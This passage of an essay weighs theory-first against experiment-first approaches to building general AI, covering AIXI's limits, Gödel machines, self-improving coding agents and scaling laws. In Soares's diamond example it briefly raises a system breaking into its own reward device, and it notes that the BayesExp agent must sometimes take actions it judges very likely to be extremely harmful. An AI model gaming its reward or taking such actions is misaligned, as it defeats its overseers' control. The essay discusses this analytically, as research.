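If the agent presses right first, it learns which world it is in. In A it gets nothing, then presses left for 2. In B it gets 5, then presses right again for another 5. The weighted total is $\frac{1}{8}\times 2+\frac{1}{16}\times 10=0.875$. Pressing left twice earns 4 in either world, for a weighted total of $\frac{1}{8}\times 4+\frac{1}{16}\times 4=0.75$, and left followed by right is worth less than that. AIXI therefore presses right. If only one press remained, it would press left, because the totals would be 0.375 for left and 0.3125 for right. The agent tries the right button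 only when it has time to use what it learns, and this follows from the formula without a special rule for exploring.

A real case would have infinitely many programs, nearly all of them much longer than these.

### What Hutter proved

Solomonoff's method has a very strong guarantee when the task is only to predict. Suppose some process generates an endless string of zeros and ones, and a program of $K$ bits is the shortest that can compute its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a zero, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole infinite string, is at most

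$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K$$

plus a constant. For a process of 1,000 bits this comes to about 347. Leaving the constant aside, the predictions should be wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 steps, however long the string goes on. Hutter thought it fair to call prediction solved, apart from the cost of computing it.

An agent that acts has no such guarantee. In one of Hutter's examples, there are two possible worlds. In the first, starting with action 0 leads to full reward for ever and starting with action 1 leads to no reward for ever. In the second, the rewards are reversed. An agent must choose its first action before it knows which world it is in, so no agent can match the best possible performance in both. Hutter's other example resembles guessing a password. If exactly one of about a million outputs earns a reward, an agent may have to try nearly all of them, although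 20 bits are enough to describe the right one.

Hutter proved some weaker results. AIXI gets the highest expected reward when the expectation is calculated with its own weights, but this is true by definition. Its estimate of how well its own policy (its complete rule for choosing actions) will do converges to the truth, though its estimates for actions it never takes may not. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. Hutter wrote in the paper, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and gave arguments for this stronger claim but no proof.

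### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language or, strictly, on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the total error changes by at most a constant, which becomes negligible with enough data.

The choice of language can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. In the example with two buttons, suppose that world B takes 5 bits in another language instead of 4, so its weight falls to 1/32. Pressing right first is now worth 0.5625 and pressing left twice is worth 0.625, so the agent presses left both times. It gets no evidence about which world is real, because the left button gives a reward of 2 in both A and B. A longer life would solve the problem in this small case, because an agent with three presses instead of two would try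 the right button.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that more experience does not always help an agent. For any policy that a computer could carry out, they constructed a language that gives a large weight to one world. In that world, everything goes on normally while the agent follows the policy, but the first departure from it brings zero reward forever. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary world, so it never gets evidence against the threat. It will keep following the policy as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so.

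The result can be absurd. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third one right, AIXI would score one third, while tossing a coin would score one half. Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable worlds, with more weight on simple worlds. Under one choice of language, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy by this measure. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike later described a choice of weights that stops AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

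Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this turned out not to distinguish it from any other policy. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable world that rewards the policy and punishes the rival, so no rival can be at least as good everywhere. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including the worst ones. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of programming language.

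No one has satisfactorily defined what makes a programming language natural, which weakens the reply that nobody would choose such a perverse one. The two authors did agree that the languages in their proofs were unnatural. But a small bias is enough to make the agent obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. Programs from the original language need only be about ten bits longer in the bad one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a related objection from an economist's perspective. It accepts Legg and Hutter's aim of judging performance across many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to weight them.

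More exploration removes the dependence on language. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed, explores so much that its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable world. But it must sometimes take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because the best achievable reward is then whatever is available inside the trap.

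### What a computable version costs

No computer can run AIXI. The formula requires knowing which programs would eventually output the observed percepts, and no procedure can determine that for every program. A computer could approach the right action by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but nobody could tell when it had found it.

Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. To prevent inflated estimates from determining the action, AIXItl admits only programs that it has proved never overestimate their reward. It finds these proofs at the start by checking every possible string up to a chosen length. In each cycle after that, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

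Hutter proved that this system does at least as well as any program within the limits, provided a short enough proof can justify the program's estimates. The comparison counts only rewards that can be justified, so a program that acts well but has no such proof will lose to one with a higher justified reward. Hutter thought good action and some kind of justification probably go together beyond a certain level of complexity, though he acknowledged that the justification might not translate into a usable estimate of reward.

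The time per cycle is of the order of $2^l\cdot t$. Take $l=100$ bits, about as much information as twelve characters of text, and suppose each program needs only a microsecond. Then

$$2^{100}\times 10^{-6}\text{ seconds}\approx 1.3\times 10^{24}\text{ seconds}\approx 4\times 10^{16}\text{ years}$$

for one action, or about three million times the age of the universe. Every further bit doubles it. The initial search for proofs typically costs much more again, because a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program.

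AIXI therefore makes a much stronger case that human-level AI can be designed in principle than that the design could run on practical amounts of computation. Hutter admitted that he seemed to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but he maintained that reducing it to questions of computation was progress. He also thought a practical system should start with special-purpose algorithms, probably many of them. Goertzel had reached the same conclusion from the other direction, but AIXI does not specify which algorithms to use.

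The best-known attempt to make AIXI practical is *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), which replaced the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to carry out. It replaced the sum over all programs with context tree weighting, a method that quickly averages over a very large family of simple models that predict the next bit from a limited stretch of recent history. It replaced the full search through futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates mostly on the promising ones. The combined agent is called MC-AIXI-CTW.

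The longer version of this work, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), covers small mazes, tic-tac-toe, biased rock-paper-scissors, three-card Kuhn poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. The same agent learned all of them by trial and error without being given the rules. It came close to the best possible play in the small games but not in Pac-Man.

This was the first approximation of AIXI that anyone could run, and it showed that the theory could lead to a working algorithm. However, the agent could pick up only patterns that its simple models could express, while the appeal of AIXI was that it could pick up any computable pattern. The experiments are good evidence that this combination of methods works on small problems, but much weaker evidence that improving the approximation step by step would lead to human-level AI.

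### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Solomonoff's predictor is simple and powerful but impossible to run. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proved that there are limits to how closely a computable method can match it while staying short enough to understand, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

His argument starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence by always writing the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor is wrong at every step. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor plus one instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails completely on some simple sequence, so a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must itself contain roughly $n$ bits.

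Such predictors exist, but Legg also proved that, beyond a certain $n$, a given set of axioms cannot prove that any particular program is one. Suppose the axioms could do so for $n$ equal to one million. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one showing that some program is such a predictor, and output that predictor. The search program needs only some fixed code and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the fact that such a predictor cannot have a description much shorter than a million bits. Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, the limit would be on the order of 1,000 bits. He wrote that work on very general prediction must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

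This result holds the predictor to a very demanding standard, because it must learn every sequence up to the limit, including ones that take an absurdly long time to generate. Legg showed in the same paper that one fixed, short predictor eventually learns any sequence whose $n$th symbol some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps. That probably includes everything an AI would have to predict in practice. The short predictor is hopelessly slow, though, because it runs every program up to a length that keeps increasing. So the theorem rules out a proof that some practical program has the full generality of Solomonoff's method, but it does not show that a human-level AI must be too complex to analyse.

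### An agent inside its world

AIXI sends actions to the world and receives percepts from it, but nothing in the world can interfere with its calculations. Any real system runs on hardware that can break. Hutter discussed a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good. The robot has no chance to learn from this, so its designers have to build in some ability to keep itself running. He compared this with the reflexes of animals and the protected childhood of humans.

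Other agents cause a more technical problem. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. It therefore never considers a world that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. The guarantees about learning do not apply in such a world, because they assume that the true world is one of those AIXI considers.

Researchers have recently tried to repair this by having an agent predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct version, "joint AIXI", which others had generally assumed without proof would fail, and reports both positive and negative results. This work is useful, but more than twenty years after Hutter's paper, theorists are still working out what the ideal agent should be when it is part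 of its world. The method's first step, solving the unlimited case, is therefore still unfinished for the kind of agent that engineers can build.

### From proof to testing

Hutter's colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber used mathematics in a different way. His Gödel machine, from 2003, does not define an ideal agent. It starts as an ordinary program that works on some task, together with a second program that searches for proofs. The designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its environment and the goal, which takes the form of a utility to maximise. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that

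$$\text{expected utility after switching now}>\text{expected utility of continuing to search}$$

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might still find by waiting. So if the axioms are true, each change is an improvement, and making it now is better than waiting. But the machine must pass up a useful change if no proof of its benefit exists or the proof would take too long to find. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible implementation of such a machine until capable agents based on language models arrived.

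Later systems gave up the proof. Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe the main example in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. It treats self-improvement as a coding task, so the agent edits its own software to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems, adds it to an archive if it still works as a coding agent, and discards it otherwise. Any agent in the archive may become the parent of the next one, even if it isn't the current best, because a mediocre agent sometimes has a feature that leads to a much better one several generations later.

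Zhang and her colleagues reported that the system's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses programming exercises in several languages. All the gains came from changes to the software around the underlying language model, which stayed the same. The system also could not change the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

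These are large improvements, and the original Gödel machine never led to a working system. But a benchmark score covers only a sample of tasks, whereas a proof would cover every situation that the axioms describe. An agent can do better on the sample and worse on something nobody tested.

In Hyperagents, a later system, the system can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates the Gödel machine's ideal by judging an agent on how well its whole line of descendants does. The old theory still has some influence here, since it makes clear that one would like to know how a change affects all later progress. But the methods come from evolutionary search and trained language models, and these systems use experiments to estimate the value of a change, which Schmidhuber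 wanted to prove.

### Better provers and the missing axioms

Schmidhuber's machine and AIXItl both needed to find proofs, and in 2003 computers were bad at finding difficult ones, but they have improved quickly since. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an internal version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the results resolved long-standing open problems or made substantial progress on them. It estimated that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public prices of an earlier model, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

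A Gödel machine must find an argument and also be certain that it is valid. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without experts. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty, because a computer can check every step. In the statement that thezvi quoted, OpenAI added that the model formalised its results after people had used it to prepare the manuscripts.

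Hutter suggested that advanced theorem provers might one day replace AIXItl's blind search for proofs, and this now seems reasonable to try. It would reduce the computation needed to start the system, but each cycle would still carry the factor of $2^l$ unless the prover also selected a small number of programs worth running. The guarantee would then cover only those programs. A better prover also could not find a proof where Legg showed that none exists.

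Whether a Gödel machine can prove that a change to itself is an improvement depends on the change. Suppose an AI system for doctors could replace one of its sorting routines with a faster one. A prover could show that the new routine always gives the same output in fewer steps, without using any facts about medicine. To justify a new method of diagnosis, it would have to prove that patients will do better on average, which would require axioms about patients, diseases and the way doctors use advice. Nobody has written these axioms, so the prover would lack the starting point it has for an open problem in mathematics.

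Soares gave an example in which the same difficulty remains even with ample computing power. A programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. AIXI's method does not solve this problem, because the programs it uses as models of the world output percepts but have no labelled part that contains the carbon. The programmer could instead set up a device that rewards the system for making diamond, but a sufficiently thorough search might find that the most rewarding plan is to break into the device. Soares wanted a model of the world in which the system could look up the carbon atoms, and still find them after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. He wrote in 2015 that nobody knew how to build such a model, even by brute force.

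Today's language models can discuss carbon and diagnosis in detail, but their knowledge is stored in the numerical settings of a network, where a prover cannot use it as axioms. So the mathematical progress of 2026 removes a good part of one obstacle but leaves the harder one, the lack of a formal model of the world. A language model could help write one, but people would then have to check its axioms by observation and experiment. For a change like the new method of diagnosis, that might take as much testing as trying the method itself.

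## The case for building and testing first

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, argued that computer science is an empirical discipline and that every new program is an experiment. They did not see testing as a fallback for when nobody could find a proof. A researcher builds the program, watches it run, takes measurements and learns something she could not have known beforehand. Programs are also easier to study than most of nature, because people can look inside them. A few runs and a look at the code are enough to show that a theorem prover has failed to overcome the combinatorial explosion, so nobody has to build a hundred copies of it to find out.

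Webmind was an experiment in this sense, since its team found out how slow the design was only by running it. Goertzel would not dispute that he learned from this, and everyone in the debate thinks tests have some use. The experimenters go further and argue that people know too little about intelligence to choose the right parts in advance, so they have to develop a design from what works in tests.

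### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued for building and testing first in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). Most AI researchers at the time had retreated to specialised problems, and some still hoped that their solutions would one day fit together. Brooks thought human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood to be correctly decomposed into the right subpieces" (quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*). If researchers divide the problem wrongly, every group can solve its own part and the solutions still won't combine into a human-level intelligence.

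Brooks shared the worry that led Goertzel to design the whole system first, but he wanted to start by building a complete creature, however simple, then put it in the real world and add abilities one at a time. He divided his robots by activity, so that one part might keep the robot from hitting things while another made it wander about. Each part had its own connection from sensors to motors and exchanged little information with the others. The robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

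These robots showed that engineers could produce useful behaviour without first working out a theory of it. But moving around an office requires few of the abilities people have, and the robots were no evidence that adding more activities would lead to language or mathematics.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that they needed robots to do so. It argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and that experiments there require much less money, effort and expertise. This looks like good advice in hindsight. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, work entirely in software, so the system can test one version after another without anyone having to repair hardware.

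### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the experimenters a historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use much more computing power. Search and learning seemed to him to be the two methods that scale in this way.

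He gave four examples. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning by self-play added to the search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, researchers had programmed their systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but later switched to neural networks that learn what to look for.

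Sutton argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is. He concluded that designers should stop trying to work out how a mind represents space, objects or other agents, and should build only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

Sutton's argument counts heavily against a design that specifies what a mind should contain, but much less against a design for a learning method, which somebody still has to invent. Shannon had described on paper the search that later won at chess, so chess, Sutton's first example, is also a success for paper design. Even the vision networks have some built-in structure, as Sutton acknowledged, because their designers assumed that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

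Sutton's lesson also leaves largely open which methods of search and learning to use, and there are many. CogPrime uses plenty of both. Goertzel could say that MOSES and PLN are general methods of the kind Sutton wanted, though Sutton would presumably object to CogPrime's division of memory into six kinds in advance. People have had to try general methods to find out which one works well.

### The alchemy dispute

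In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi criticised his own field while accepting an award at NIPS, then the main conference on neural networks. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers were accumulating tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares this with the state of cryptography before Shannon and others gave it a theory.

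Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

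LeCun's best example came from his own field. Neural networks had no guarantee that training would settle on a good solution, although in practice it usually did. Researchers therefore abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with better proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The example shows a real cost of insisting on theory first, and Poggio's dismissal of deep networks in 2012 was a late case of the same mistake. The list of inventions is weaker evidence, since it leaves out all the devices that people built without a theory and that never worked. It does spoil Goertzel's comparison with powered flight, though, because on LeCun's account the aeroplane came from people who built first. (LeCun was not against designing on paper, as his own architecture of 2022 shows.)

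Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments. They had not asked for theory to come first. They wanted people to run small, controlled tests to find out why something happens, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score goes up. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and that newcomers were confused because nobody explained the field in terms of simple experiments and simple theorems.

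A failure can start in a low-level detail of a design. In one of Rahimi and Recht's cases, a change in how a computer rounded numbers wrecked someone's training run. The computer had rounded a setting in Adam, a common method for adjusting a network during training, from 0.999 to 1, which led to divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht classed this as an ordinary software bug, but they had other cases in which adding the same numbers in a different order led to a very different training result. Nobody could have found either problem by examining the architecture.

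Both sides in the dispute would build first, but they disagreed about how much explanation people owe afterwards. Neither argued that people could judge a learning system without running it.

### How developers choose a change to a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its error, or loss, is higher when it gave a lower probability to the text that actually comes next. If it gave the correct word a probability of one half, the loss is $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$, and if it gave one tenth, the loss is about 2.3. Most current language models are versions of the Transformer, an architecture from 2017. Its layers alternate between attention, which lets each word draw information from other words in proportion to their relevance, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately.

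Suppose an engineer has an idea for a better kind of attention. She trains a small model with it and an otherwise identical baseline without it. She trains the baseline several times from different random starting points to see how much its score varies by luck. If the new version beats the baseline by more than that, she tries the idea again in a larger model. If it still helps, it may go into the final system, which costs too much to train for her to test every idea there.

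For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google reimplemented more than 40 changes proposed by other researchers to see whether they still helped when compared under similar conditions. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. They kept the training settings fixed with few exceptions, and held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant. They trained each version once in full, on about 34 billion pieces of text, and five more times for an eighth as long to measure how much results varied by chance. They then tested the models on language understanding, summarising and answering questions, and trained them separately on translation.

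Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested did not help. The ones that did were usually small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase the team used for the comparison. To check for mistakes in their code, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was right. The team also tried to improve one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 other combinations of settings. Only two of these beat the first attempt, and the best was still worse than the baseline after the same amount of training, with a loss of 2.265 compared with 2.182.

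Each of the 40 ideas had an argument behind it, working code and promising results from its inventors' own tests, yet most of them failed when other people put them into a different program. If an argument and a successful test are not enough to judge one small change to a network, an argument alone can hardly be enough to judge the design of a mind. However, the comparison is biased against changes that need their own settings, and it tested most changes at only one network size.

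### A repeat at larger sizes

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, they tested 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and retested some of them at 3 billion. They scored each model by its average on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

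Testing 19 changes risks mistaking luck for progress. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be a 62 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Zhao and colleagues therefore required stronger evidence for each change, and only two improvements met that standard. The table shows these two and two other changes whose results were unexpected.

| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2 billion (points) | Difference at 3 billion (points) |
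|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Ignores any word that would get less than an equal share of attention | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Rescales signals before attention but after the feed-forward part | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Combines a rescaling step in attention with a gate in the feed-forward part | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Sigmoid attention | Scores each word separately instead of dividing up a fixed total | −16.1 | −18.0 |

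HybridNorm passed the first trial but failed the second, when Zhao and colleagues ran it three times at the larger size and each run collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. This was probably because rescaling after the feed-forward part lets signals grow from layer to layer, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Researchers had known about this kind of instability since 2020, so a theorist might have warned that the change was risky, but would have had trouble predicting that 24 layers would be safe and 28 would not.

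The small trials were still informative. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline again, and both of the bad ones that finished did badly again. But the order among the promising ones changed a lot. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU rose from an unremarkable result to first, while Softpick fell from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues ran each change only once at the larger size, so some of this reordering may be luck.

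Engineers also have to choose the right measurement. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent over the baseline but lowered the test average by 16 points. Narang and colleagues found a similar case, in which a change to attention raised the loss by 2 per cent and lowered the language understanding score from about 72 to 54.

### An improvement that nobody could explain

Among the changes that did carry over in 2021 was a gate in the feed-forward part of the Transformer. A standard feed-forward part multiplies its input $x$ by a table of learned numbers and passes the result through a simple curve. The gated version makes two such products and multiplies them together:

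$$F_1(x)\odot\sigma(F_2(x))$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two learned products, $\sigma$ is the curve, and $\odot$ multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other. The second list therefore controls how much of the first gets through. With one choice of curve, this lowered the final loss from the baseline's 1.838 to 1.789 with almost no slowdown.

Noam Shazeer had proposed these versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), reporting that they worked, were simple and had no obvious drawbacks. He offered no explanation for their success, joking that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Shazeer was also one of Narang's co-authors and had helped to write the code they used, so their result was not a fully independent check. However, the gate is now widely used outside Google, and Zhao and colleagues included it in their baseline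 as a standard component.

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) says the reasons for this success are still poorly understood, and looks for them in how the gate affects the course of training. So for at least six years developers have used a component with a one-line formula because they could measure its benefit, though they could not derive it. Someone in 2019 who judged designs only by the arguments for them would have had no reason to prefer this one.

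### Where the progress came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that progress isn't just the sum of many small improvements like this one, which a patient experimenter could find by continuing to test. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000. They then removed improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more computation it needed without them.

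Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient than an LSTM, the main kind of language network before 2017, but the measured figure at this small scale was 7.9. Goertzel's hypothesis of cognitive synergy suggests the reverse, that parts could achieve more together than separately. These changes were adjustments to a single network, not different kinds of memory, so they don't refute him. But they show that a designer can't assume the gains from good parts will multiply.

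The missing efficiency seems to have come from changes whose benefit grows with scale. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary, while a Transformer relates each word directly to the others. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the computing power of 2023 and estimated that the change of architecture had improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between the size of the model and the amount of training text improved it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the efficiency gain the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

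The total came to about 3,360, which differs from the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The extrapolation is also very long. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the factor of 352 considerably. The evidence that the advantage grows within the range they tested is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size in 2023.

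This result is somewhat encouraging for believers in architecture, since one architectural change apparently mattered more than all the tuning combined. But it also means such a change is hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that the most valuable ideas may look modest in a small trial, and some may even do worse there. An engineer following the usual procedure would discard those. Someone judging on paper would have no measurements and would have to guess both the slope of the curve and the scale at which the idea starts to help.

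### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers can predict some things about a system before it runs, so the experimenters' position is too strong if it means that nobody can. Developers of large language models cannot afford to train one many times, so they use scaling laws to predict roughly how it will perform. These are measured curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power.

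OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a clear case. The company wanted to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own computer code that was not in the training data. It trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

$$L(C)=aC^b+c$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the amount of computation. The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain however much computation one used, partly because nobody can always guess what a programmer will type next. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the other part of the loss shrinks as $C$ grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any results from it, and the final loss came out very close.

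OpenAI did not publish its values for $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the numbers in this example are invented. Let GPT-4's computation be 1.

| Computation | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 4.2 | |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 1.4 (predicted) | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 (predicted) | 0.2 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation brings half the improvement of the one before. Continuing the pattern gives a loss of 1.2 for the full model, and the curve is $L(C)=0.2\,C^{-0.15}+1$. But the prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the third small model had scored 1.85 instead of 1.80, the predicted loss would have been about 1.33. OpenAI therefore needed training methods that behaved very predictably at every size, and it described developing them as a large part of the project.

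People mainly want a language model to be capable, not just to have a low loss, so OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems called HumanEval. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method also requires the small models to solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't predict abilities that appear only in the large model, which are the ones people would most like to know about in advance.

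OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew. The trend suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better. The loss curve doesn't help in such cases, because nobody can tell from a loss of 1.2 whether a model will pass a bar exam.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies one cause, which applies to multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent. If the three wrong answers get 20 per cent each, the model chooses correctly, but if one of them gets 45 per cent, it chooses wrongly. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, but the loss depends only on the probability of the right one.

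Scaling laws can also be wrong about the quantities they describe. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from scaling laws that developers with more computing power should use most of the increase for larger models and relatively little for more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at the same rate. According to later research cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the 2020 result was wrong partly because the experiments were too small and left out some parameters. Developers who followed it would have wasted more computation as their models grew.

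Researchers are still improving these forecasts. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) adds a statistical correction to the results of small trials of systems that recommend products or films. The correction helped most where the small trials were most misleading, and in the worst case it cut the average error by 80 per cent.

Testing smaller systems lets developers judge a design before building it at full size, which can save a great deal of money. But it requires smaller systems of the same kind that already work. An engineer can test a scale model of an aircraft before building the full-size one, and OpenAI did something similar, but Goertzel had no series of smaller working CogPrimes to measure.

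### The search for a theory of deep learning

A good theory would let engineers calculate the curve from the design, without first training a series of small models. Several attempts at one explain at least why the curves have their shape, and most attribute it to the data. In the version by Eric Michaud and colleagues, a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Later skills are rarer, so each one reduces the average loss by less, and the curve flattens in a regular way.

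The result of Gundlach's comparison of the LSTM with the Transformer is hard to explain with any theory based only on the data, since both networks learned from the same kind of text and one curve was steeper. Other theorists had already expected large changes of architecture to change the slope. Another approach, singular learning theory, is a general mathematical account of learning that drops assumptions neural networks violate. Some researchers hope it will explain why trained networks do well on examples they have never seen.

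These theories explain patterns that people have already measured. Engineers cannot yet use them to calculate $a$, $b$ and $c$ for a new architecture without training anything. LeCun would say that this is the normal order, and deep learning has followed it so far. If a theory made such calculations possible, the case for building first would be much weaker, because it rests largely on the lack of a better way to find out.

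### When AI systems run the experiments

AI systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can now carry out parts of this work themselves, so experiments take much less human time. Experiments are still needed, though, and automating them enlarges the problem that Zhao and colleagues had with 19 changes. If an AI system tests 1,000 useless ideas at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will seem to make a difference, half of them for the better. Ruling these out takes repeated and larger trials, which use a lot of computing power.

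*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Gundlach's result to show how computing power could hold back automated research. It offers a deliberately extreme formula,

$$C=\min(A,T)\cdot T$$

in which $C$ now stands for an AI system's capability, $A$ for the quality of the available algorithms and $T$ for the computing power used in training. Suppose $A$ and $T$ are both 10, so capability is 100. If automated researchers raise $A$ to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because the computers are too small to benefit from the better algorithms. If $T$ then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400, whereas with the old algorithms it would have reached only 200.

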